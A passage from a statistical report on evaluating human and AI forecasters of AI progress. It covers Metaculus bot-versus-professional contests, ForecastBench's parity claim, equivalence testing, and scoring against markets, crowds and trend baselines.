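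Himmelstein and colleagues tried this in 2021 on data from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Among 326 volunteers recruited on the web, the model's skill estimates from one set of 94 questions had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy on another 94. Ordinary Brier scores, transformed to be roughly normally distributed, did slightly better at 0.36. Among 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, the correlations were 0.53 for the model and 0.54 for Brier scores. The model may give fairer comparisons when people forecast at different times, but in these data its estimates from a short record predicted accuracy on other questions no better than Brier scores did.

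Other measures do not need the questions to resolve. Proxy scoring measures how far a forecaster's predictions are from the crowd's consensus, on the theory that the crowd is usually close to the truth. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, when two forecasters were compared, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was also more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time. Proxy scoring would be a risky way to choose an adviser on AI, because if the crowd expects too little progress, it penalises people who disagree for good reason.

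Himmelstein also led the development of the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines real forecasting questions with cognitive tasks such as extending a pattern or updating a probability on new evidence. The full test accounts for more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings, equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.8. The cognitive tasks alone account for about 40%, but they can be scored immediately, whereas the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so the ministry could use it to shorten a list of human applicants but not to choose between finalists.

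Researchers would need to validate these tasks again for an AI adviser, because their link to forecasting comes from studies of people. A language model might solve every number series and still forecast badly.

### Bots against professional forecasters

In Metaculus's contests, a team of ten bots, chosen using separate questions, faces a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from the bots' 348, and 93 of those drawn counted in the comparison. Bots had two hours for each question, while professionals had two days and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

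On a binary question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', and a score of −1.25 means that it was about 1% lower.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
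| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is a calculation from the P value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, which implies a standard error of about 3.2.

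In the first four seasons, the bots seem to get better, then worse, then worse again, but Metaculus points out that the results are also compatible with a constant true score of about −15. About 90 questions a season were enough to show that the professionals were ahead, but not whether the bots were catching up. By contrast, the 18.8-point jump between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so chance in the selection of questions is very unlikely to explain it.

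### What the spring 2026 result could detect

The spring comparison used 99 shared questions. Its confidence interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.8 points and a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the sample-size formula, a contest of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, or about 5 points. If the professionals were truly ahead by 1.25 points, the contest had only about a 10% chance of showing it. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons of the same length.

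In the second quarter of 2025, the standard deviation was more than twice as large, at about 42 points, but the gap was 16 times as large, so about 34 questions would have been enough to detect it with 80% power. As the bots have improved, the two teams' forecasts have become more similar, which has reduced the noise, but the gap has shrunk much faster. Each further step towards equality is therefore harder to measure, as the simple model of forecasting errors predicts.

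The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less informative. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more. Confirming a gap of 0.26 points with the same noise would take more than 1,000 times as many questions.

All these figures assume that the shared questions are independent. Metaculus gives every question a weight of 1 in this comparison, although it gives related questions less weight in the larger bot contest. If the spring score differences had a correlation of just 0.01 between questions, the design effect would be about 2, and the smallest detectable gap would rise from 5 points to about 7.

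Metaculus reports that the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, although the bots' wins were often larger. If both teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win most questions and still have a worse expected score, so this result alone doesn't show that the professionals were better. Suppose each event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 90%. The first wins nine questions out of ten but is the worse forecaster, because the occasional loss is so large.

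Rankings of individuals are noisier than the team comparison. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer only four did. Professionals who read one another's reasoning are likely to share errors as well as insights, so their results are not independent confirmations. The differences between individual bots are also small. Among the bots that Metaculus runs with an identical prompt, the one using GPT-5.1 came first in spring with an average of 11.3 points, and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting averaged 8.6. After almost 300 questions, their 95% intervals still overlapped widely.

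Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, not their average. One bot in 41st place had an average high enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Using totals prevents a bot from winning on a short, lucky record, but it can also rank a reliable bot with moderate skill above a better one that missed many questions.

AI systems have also done well in tournaments open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, though he now works with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies taking part.

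### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test designed to compare AI systems with people, provides far larger samples. Every two weeks, it gives AI systems 1,000 questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data.

The questions come from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, and their questions cover one-off events such as elections. The other five are databases. Software uses templates to generate questions from them, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by 10% or whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature on a later date. Forecasters answer each database question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others and ask for the probability that both, one or neither will happen.

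For the human comparison in July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. Each superforecaster received 20 random questions and could add more. The superforecasters worked alone for about half of the nine-day period, then saw one another's forecasts and discussed them. Each question received an average of eight forecasts from superforecasters, and Karger and colleagues scored the median.

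| Forecaster | Brier score in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.121 |
| Best AI system (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecasts) | 0.122 |
| Best AI system without the crowd's forecasts | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the public was statistically significant (P < 0.001). Because everyone answered the same questions, the test could detect the difference even though the superforecasters' 95% interval (0.076 to 0.116) overlapped with the public's (0.101 to 0.141).

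The test assumes that questions are independent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating their confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics or if most events are related. They take some reassurance from the variety of sources, which probably helps but can't remove every shared cause. About a ninth of the questions concern financial data from Yahoo Finance, and a general rise in the stock market can move many share prices together. A database question asked for four dates within six months also counts as four results, so the comparison with people included 498 results from 200 questions. Results from the same question are likely to be related.

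A lead of about 0.025 over both the public and the best AI system is large enough to be convincing even with a fair amount of correlation. If the true standard error were twice the calculated one, a P value of 0.001 would become about 0.1, so the conclusion is not completely safe. Later rounds did support it, though. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* still listed superforecasters first, with a score of 0.086 compared with 0.103 for the two best AI systems.

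### The July 2026 parity result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The one-sided P value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On questions from markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

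A P value of 0.41 is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it. Suppose the score difference between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. After 20 questions, an observed gap of 0.005 gives a one-sided P value of 0.41, and the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.05. After 20,000 questions, a gap of 0.00016 gives the same P value, but the interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.002. The second interval is narrow enough to show that the forecasters are practically equal, but we learn almost nothing from the first.

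The benchmark's growing number of questions doesn't fully solve this problem. New rounds reduce the uncertainty about the AI systems, but the superforecasters' score still comes from 200 questions in 2024. Since the two groups answered different questions, the institute has to estimate each question's difficulty to compare them, and errors in those estimates also remain.

ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none had beaten the market prices they were given once he adjusted for the number of tests. With so many entrants, luck has probably inflated the top system's score.

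### How to test for equality

In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that two forecasters differ by an important amount and look for evidence that they don't, whereas in the usual test they start by assuming that the forecasters are equal.

The ministry must first choose a margin, the largest difference it would ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the claim that the AI is worse by at least the margin and one against the claim that it is better by at least that much. If it rejects both claims, it concludes that the two are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

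For Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, so the bots and professionals would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 4. For the summer contest, the interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so they would not count as equivalent even with a margin of 5. The difference was not significant in an ordinary test in either season, and the summer P value was close to 1, but the spring result is the better evidence of near-equality.

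The next table shows how many questions an equivalence test would need for 80% power, using the spring standard deviation of about 18 points and assuming the teams are truly equal.

| Margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 110 |
| 2 points | About 710 |
| 1 point | About 2,800 |

If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, showing equivalence within a 2-point margin would take about 3,600 questions, because the lead would be only 0.75 points below the margin.

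The ministry must choose the margin before it sees the data, because otherwise it could always find one wide enough to declare equality. A sensible margin depends on what the forecasts are for. An AI forecaster that is slightly worse may still be preferable if it can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In that case the ministry needs only the one of the two tests that rules out the AI being much worse, since it doesn't matter if the AI is better.

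The institute did not publish a margin with its parity result. It describes parity as likely, notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warns that the result may change as more questions resolve and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

### Objections to the human comparison

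The strongest public criticism comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. It says those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. This is a little unfair to the study, which included a group stage in the second half of the exercise. But nine days is a short time, and nobody updated the forecasts in the following months. Research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently outperform individuals, so a fully supported team might well have scored better.

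In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment calls the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head, but credits the institute with a serious attempt to bridge the gap.

Another objection concerns the choice of questions. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, while ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi will outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. An AI system can also copy the market prices it receives. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had been shown.

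As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. That may be true, but the Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14, and many of those followed from the same economic conditions. Skill is hard to separate from luck on a record that short. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals had led by a large margin in all of its contests. That was a fair summary of most of the period up to mid-2025, but not of spring 2026.

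The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The round would test people and current AI systems on the same questions. If it again used 200 independent questions and the two sides' forecasts typically differed by 0.1, the smallest gap in Brier score it could reliably detect would be about 0.02. The superforecasters' lead earlier in 2026 was 0.017, so the new round might miss a lead of that size.

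### From general questions to AI progress

A ministry with only 40 resolved AI questions could use an adviser's much longer record on other subjects as a prior. How much this helps depends on how well forecasting skill transfers between fields. The best evidence in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review is Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. Experts' scores inside and outside their specialty had a correlation of 0.39 for calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and 0.31 for discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The correlations between short-term and long-term forecasts were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination.

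These are correlations between noisy scores, so the correlations between the underlying skills are probably higher. Still, they suggest that general skill is a useful but incomplete guide to skill on AI questions. Suppose that true skill on general questions and on AI questions has a correlation of 0.4, and that a long general record places a candidate two standard deviations above the other candidates. In the earlier shrinkage example, candidates' true leads over the crowd had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the ministry should expect this candidate to lead the crowd by about 0.008 on AI questions before any have resolved. A lead of 0.02 on 40 AI questions, with no general record, supported an estimate of only 0.006. With both records, the estimate is about 0.011.

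This calculation assumes that AI is an ordinary field, and it may not be. Alexander describes it as an anomaly in which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, and AI then solved one. Alexander adds that some experts doubt there is anything to explain. A few years of surprises in the same direction could reflect a single shared cause.

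Habits that work well on general questions could contribute to such errors. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This was good advice in the second quarter of 2025, when 80% of the binary questions in the bot contest resolved No. But a forecaster with the same habit could repeatedly give too low a probability that AI will pass a new threshold. The ministry can't detect this from a general record. If two candidates both learned to favour the status quo, their general records may correctly show which of them forecasts more carefully, even though both expect too little from AI.

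## Scoring against crowds and prediction markets

Suppose the ministry is choosing between two advisers who answered different questions about AI. Prediction market prices were already near 0% or 100% on adviser D's questions, such as whether a company would release a model it had announced. Prices on adviser E's questions were near 50%. D has a Brier score of 0.05 and E has 0.20, but D's much better score may reflect easier questions rather than greater skill.

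| Adviser | Brier score | Typical market price | Market's Brier score on the same questions | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | 4% or 96% | 0.04 | 0.01 worse |
| E | 0.20 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 better |

D did slightly worse than someone who simply copied the market price, which anyone can look up. E did much better than the market.

The choice of questions usually affects a Brier score far more than the forecaster's skill does. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran 12 forecasting methods on 400 questions, five times each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between methods accounted for 2.7%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models and attributes 85.2% of the variation to questions and 0.5% to models. Both studies covered only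 AI systems, which tend to resemble one another, so skill would probably matter more in a mixed group of people.

### Three scores that use a baseline

The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline by taking a ratio:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who matches the baseline gets 0. D's skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.04 = −0.25, and E's is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20.

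The ratio is unstable when the baseline's score is close to zero. Suppose the market correctly prices 40 unrelated events at 4% each, and an adviser says 6% for all of them. There is a 20% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the market scores 0.0016, the adviser scores 0.0036, and the skill score is −1.25, which looks very poor. If one event happens, the skill score is −0.04, and if two happen, it is zero. The market's Brier score minus the adviser's stays between −0.002 and zero in all three cases. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a paper from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, uses differences instead of ratios for this reason.

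Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

Peer score = 100 × (forecaster's log score − average log score of all the others)

If three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

A positive peer score shows that a forecaster did better than the average participant, not that they did better than the crowd's combined forecast. In this example, the crowd's median forecast of 60% scores about +4 against the three individuals if the event happens and +10 if it doesn't. Metaculus notes that its crowd forecast has a positive peer score, because combining forecasts removes some individual errors. An adviser therefore has to beat the crowd's peer score, not just zero, to show that the ministry couldn't have done as well by reading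 the crowd forecast.

ForecastBench, the continuing test of AI forecasters, uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Murphy gives the formula for one question:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a question taken from a prediction market or forecasting platform, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price or crowd forecast. A question that the market priced at 10% has a difficulty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Questions generated from databases have no price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well all the AI systems did on them, allowing for how good each system is. Adding the average difficulty changes every score by the same amount, and its only purpose is to make the scores look more like ordinary Brier scores.

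That last step can cause confusion. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' published score on market questions (higher is better) fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market had not changed. The average difficulty of the benchmark's questions had risen by 37%, which lowered every score calculated from it.

The published scale is the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The institute at first described the index as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best only by reporting their true beliefs, but conceded the error after a reader questioned it. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who believes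 an event has a 70% chance would do best to say 100%. The problem fades as the number of questions grows, because the index averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. For a record of 40 questions, the ministry can avoid the problem by reporting the difference in Brier scores.

### When a baseline changes the ranking

If D and E had answered the same questions, subtracting the market's score would have changed both of their scores by the same amount. With S for an adviser's average score and B for the baseline's:

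(S_D − B) − (S_E − B) = S_D − S_E

The ranking, the gap between the advisers, its P value and the number of questions needed to detect it all stay the same. The peer score likewise ranks forecasters in the same order as the plain log score if everyone answers every question. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* checked the result for Brier scores on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Within each round, all the AI systems had answered the same questions, and ranking them by their lead over the market gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

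A baseline therefore helps to compare an adviser with a rival who answered different questions, as D and E did, but it adds nothing if both answered the same 40 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested several scores by simulating forecasters whose true skill it knew. The table shows the rank correlations that Dominus quotes from the institute's methodology paper. A value of 1 means the score ranked the forecasters in exactly the order of their true skill.

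| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The peer score probably does worse than the adjusted score because it depends on who else answers. An adviser who forecasts alongside experts gets a lower peer score than one who makes equally good forecasts alongside beginners. The market's score on a question doesn't depend on who else the ministry is testing. But the institute designed the adjusted score for its own benchmark, where AI systems join at different times, and the figures may not apply to a small set of AI questions.

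A forecaster's lead over the market depends somewhat on the type of question, although difficulty adjustment assumes it doesn't. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how close the market price was to 50% and found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is close to 0% or 100%. On a question priced at 3%, a forecaster can barely improve on the price but can do much worse. The gap between the two kinds of question was 0.035 for all forecasters together and 0.013 for the 90 who were not clearly worse than the market.

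Answering only uncertain questions could therefore add roughly 0.01 to a good adviser's apparent lead. This effect could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between D and E, which differ by 0.06 relative to the market.

The adjustment is also less certain when forecasters have few questions in common. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions. Comparing the two depended on other AI systems that shared questions with each, and every such link adds some error.

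### Less noise in a single adviser's score

A baseline can also make one adviser's result more precise. Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening, the adviser says 80% and the crowd says 70%. The two forecasts are equally good, since each is off by 5 percentage points.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
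| Crowd's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Adviser's score minus the crowd's | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.087 |

Subtracting the crowd's score cuts the standard deviation to a third. The number of questions needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the ministry needs only a ninth as many. It would need about 170 independent questions like this one to estimate the adviser's average Brier score with a standard error of 0.02, but only about 19 to estimate the difference from the crowd equally precisely.

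The benefit of scoring against the crowd depends on how close the adviser's forecasts are to the crowd's, because the noise in a score difference is proportional to the gap between the two forecasts, as in MacKay's formula. A plain Brier score is as noisy as a comparison with someone who always says 50%, so switching to the crowd reduces the noise on a question only if the adviser's forecast is closer to the crowd's than to 50%. If the adviser says 60% and the crowd says 30%, subtracting the crowd's score triples the standard deviation. Across a varied list of questions, subtracting the crowd's score also removes differences in difficulty, which can make up for the added noise. But an adviser who often disagrees with the crowd will still have a noisier record against it than one who rarely does.

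Even with less noise, it is hard to prove that an adviser beats the crowd. Suppose the crowd still says 70% but the adviser gives the true probability, 75%. The adviser's expected lead is only 0.0025, and detecting it would take about 2,350 questions by the earlier sample-size formula.

### When the crowd misjudges the pace

Scoring against a baseline does not remove the effect of a shared driver if the baseline is wrong about that driver. In the earlier example, each question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one. Suppose the market prices every question at 50%, which is correct before the year begins. The table shows the expected lead over the market for advisers who give the same forecast on every question.

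| Adviser's forecast | Lead in a fast year | Lead in a slow year | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 70% | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 95% | 0.07 | −0.47 | −0.20 |

In a fast year, all three can expect to beat the market, even the one who is absurdly confident. If the ministry has 30 candidates and most are optimists, most will appear to have beaten the market after a fast year, but all for the same reason, so the 30 results don't confirm one another.

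Subtracting the crowd's score can even make a forecaster's result depend more on the pace of AI progress. Suppose an adviser forecasts 70% on half the questions and 40% on the rest, while the crowd forecasts 60% and 30%. If a fast year raises every event's chance by 20 percentage points, the adviser's average Brier score improves by only 0.02, because a loss on the 40% forecasts partly offsets the gain on the 70% forecasts. The adviser's score relative to the crowd's improves by 0.04, because the adviser's forecast is higher than the crowd's on every question and so gains on the crowd's in both halves.

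To check for this when an adviser's forecasts average 10 percentage points above the crowd's, the ministry can add 10 points to each of the crowd's forecasts and compare their scores again. If the adviser's lead disappears, it came only from being more optimistic than the crowd. If part of it remains, the adviser probably also knew something about which benchmarks or companies would move fastest.

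### AI forecasters against the market

Markets are a demanding baseline. Dominus compared the market with 527 ForecastBench entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, no entry was significantly better than the market, and 442 were significantly worse.

The baseline was slightly harder to beat than the price forecasters saw, although Dominus describes it as that price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from about ten days before the deadline but calculates difficulty from the price on the deadline itself. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so an entry that copied the older price on all of them would have scored 0.0076 worse than the baseline. Some of the 442 may have done little worse than copy the price they saw.

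Two entries came close to a significant lead over the market. Cassi AI's leading system was ahead by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median by 0.017. Each lead would be significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus considers it fair to test them without correcting for multiple tests because others had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, because the benchmark had included them from the start as its human standard. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it already had a high score, so luck may have contributed to its selection.

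The corrected test had little power to confirm either lead. Cassi's system would have needed a lead of about 0.035 to pass on its own, given the width of its confidence interval. The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions. If their true lead is 0.017, a single test would need about 110 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results therefore show clearly that most entries are worse than the market, but they don't rule out that the best ones are better.

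Murphy reports a system that beat a simple baseline, which used the market price for 200 market questions and historical frequencies for 200 database questions. The system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index and the baseline scored 69.9, a statistically significant difference. Most of the evidence comes from the database questions, where the system led by 4.5 points. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions was not significant. It trailed by 0.1 points on the 100 market questions from late October 2025 and led by 5.1 points on the 100 from two weeks later, so results from 100 market questions are evidently very noisy.

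The overall lead is also less certain than the test suggests, because many database questions resolved on several dates and the test treated these results as independent. The system made its forecasts after the events, using searches that filtered out later information. A second AI model flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results as leaking such information. Murphy's result is good evidence that an AI system can improve on historical frequencies, but not that it can beat a market.

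*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that active prediction markets were more accurate than an AI system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The system forecast 322 questions about politics, economics, AI and technology on five dates each, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. All the questions resolved within about seven weeks in spring 2025, and the five forecasts on each question are closely related, so the result contains much less information than 1,610 independent questions would.

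### Copying the price

An adviser can get an excellent Brier score by looking up the market price and repeating it. GPT-4.5 seems to have nearly done this on ForecastBench. Bastani and colleagues report that it gave the exact price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and that half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. It ranked first among AI systems on market questions, ahead of newer models.

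The benchmark runs its own test models both with and without the market price. In Dominus's analysis, the typical score on market questions was 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models typically did slightly worse than the price they were given.

Better research can reverse that result. Alur and colleagues tested a language model on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without the market price and with and without news search.

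| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price but no search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search but no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

The sample is small, but the order makes sense, because only with search could the model find recent news that the price may not have reflected. However, some of its advantage with search could have come from leaked information about the outcomes.

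The ministry can read the market price without paying an adviser, so it should care about what the adviser adds to that price. An adviser can be less accurate than the market and still be useful. Suppose the market's typical error is 0.1, the adviser's is 0.15, and the two errors are unrelated. The market's errors add 0.010 to its Brier score, and the adviser's add 0.0225. If the ministry blends the two forecasts and gives the market 70% of the weight, the blend's errors add only 0.007. Alur and colleagues found that on their active markets, a blend of the system and the market was more accurate than either alone.

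*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measures this contribution directly. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds an AI's forecasts and checks how much the fit improves. Across 370,972 forecasts, the improvement was about 0.001 log points per question, and it didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself. Most of the AI forecasts came from models without research tools, which may explain why Alur and colleagues found a useful contribution and this paper did not.

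This measure works better for groups than for individuals. When the paper split each round's questions into random halves, an AI's ranking by Brier score on one half had a correlation of 0.87 with its ranking on the other. For rankings by contribution beyond the price, the correlation was 0.09. In the blending example, showing that the adviser improves on the market would take about 2,400 independent questions with a true probability of 50%. A ministry with 40 questions can't measure the adviser's contribution, but it can check whether the adviser's forecasts ever differ from the market's, and it has no reason to pay for them if they don't.

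Hiding the crowd's forecast is a simpler safeguard. Metaculus hides it for the first part of many tournament questions and can give forecasts from that period extra weight. If the market is public, the ministry could ask advisers to forecast before it opens, or write its own questions and collect the crowd's forecasts privately.

### When to take the price

The adviser's forecast should be compared with the market price at the same moment. In June 2025, a market was open on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of the year. Alur and colleagues report that Elon Musk announced on 27 June that the release would come just after 4 July, and that the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. An adviser who said 97% the next day would have beaten the previous week's price without knowing anything that traders didn't.

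Even an ordinary delay between the baseline and the forecast can affect the comparison. On ForecastBench, the later market price scored 0.0076 better than the price from ten days earlier, a difference almost half the size of the superforecasters' lead over the market. An adviser who forecasts ten days after the baseline price was recorded could gain about that much just by copying the latest price.

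Metaculus's spot scores avoid the problem by comparing only the forecasts in place at one fixed moment, usually when the crowd's forecast becomes visible. For tournaments in which people forecast at different times, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 before it, each from a different person. This baseline changes as news arrives, but on a question with few forecasters, the oldest of the 11 may be weeks old.

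### Thin markets and small crowds

Markets on AI may be less accurate than the busiest markets on elections or interest rates. Alur and colleagues excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, and their overall score combines AI with politics and economics. Their result is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a small AI market, such as one on next year's best score on a particular benchmark.

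In a thin market, a few trades set the price, and it may predate the latest news. An adviser with a typical error of 0.07 would trail an active market with a typical error of 0.03 by 0.004 in average squared error, but would lead a thin market with a typical error of 0.1 by 0.005. The ministry should record the trading volume with each price, because a lead over a thin market is weaker evidence of skill than a lead over an active one.

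Prices can also differ from probabilities for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose traders believe an event has a 1% chance of happening within the next year, but a Yes contract that pays $1 costs 4 cents. Someone who bets on No pays 96 cents for an expected 99 cents a year later, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays more, nobody has much reason to correct the price. An adviser could then score slightly better than the market on many questions by forecasting a probability below the market price for every long shot, which requires no knowledge of AI.

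A small market is also easy to influence. An adviser who bets in it can push the price towards their own forecast, which hides any disagreement, or push the price away from their forecast just before the ministry records it, and then appear to beat the market. Averaging the price over several days makes such manipulation more expensive.

A small crowd causes a similar problem if it includes the adviser. Suppose the adviser says 70% and four other people say 50%, so the average of all five is 54%. If the event happens, the adviser's lead is 0.16 against the other four but only 0.12 against all five. The peer score avoids this by comparing each forecaster only with the others. With hundreds of forecasters, the effect is negligible.

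Using only questions that have a market price also narrows the range of topics in a forecasting record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasting platforms favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and finds little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over to other forecasting. A ministry that needs advice on AI in hospitals may find many markets on model releases but none on how hospitals use AI.

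### Trend extrapolation as a baseline

Where no useful market exists, the ministry can extend a past trend as a baseline. For a benchmark score, it could fit a line to past results and use their typical distance from the line to set the spread of a probability distribution for next year's score. For database questions, it can use Murphy's historical frequencies. These baselines cost almost nothing, and an adviser can't influence them.

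The ministry has to choose the baseline formula before the year begins, because reasonable choices can give very different answers. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 40% last year. Adding another 20 points gives 60%, doubling again gives 80%, and continuing the trend in the log odds, which makes gains shrink as scores approach 100%, gives 64%. An adviser who expects 70% could look cautious against the 80% baseline but bold against the other two.

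A trend is usually easier to beat than a market because it doesn't account for the news. If a laboratory has already announced a score of 65%, anyone who read the announcement will beat a trend that predicts 60%. Beating the trend shows that an adviser improved on a simple calculation. On questions without a market, that may be all the ministry can test. Where there is a market, the ministry can score the adviser against both baselines. An adviser who beats the trend but not the market may only be following the news, and the ministry could get the same information from the market price.

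## How closely measures of AI progress move together

The fast-year example assumed a ρ of 0.36, but the ministry needs to know the correlation for real questions about AI. Researchers have studied a related correlation in some detail, the one between AI models' scores on different benchmarks.

### Common factors in benchmark scores

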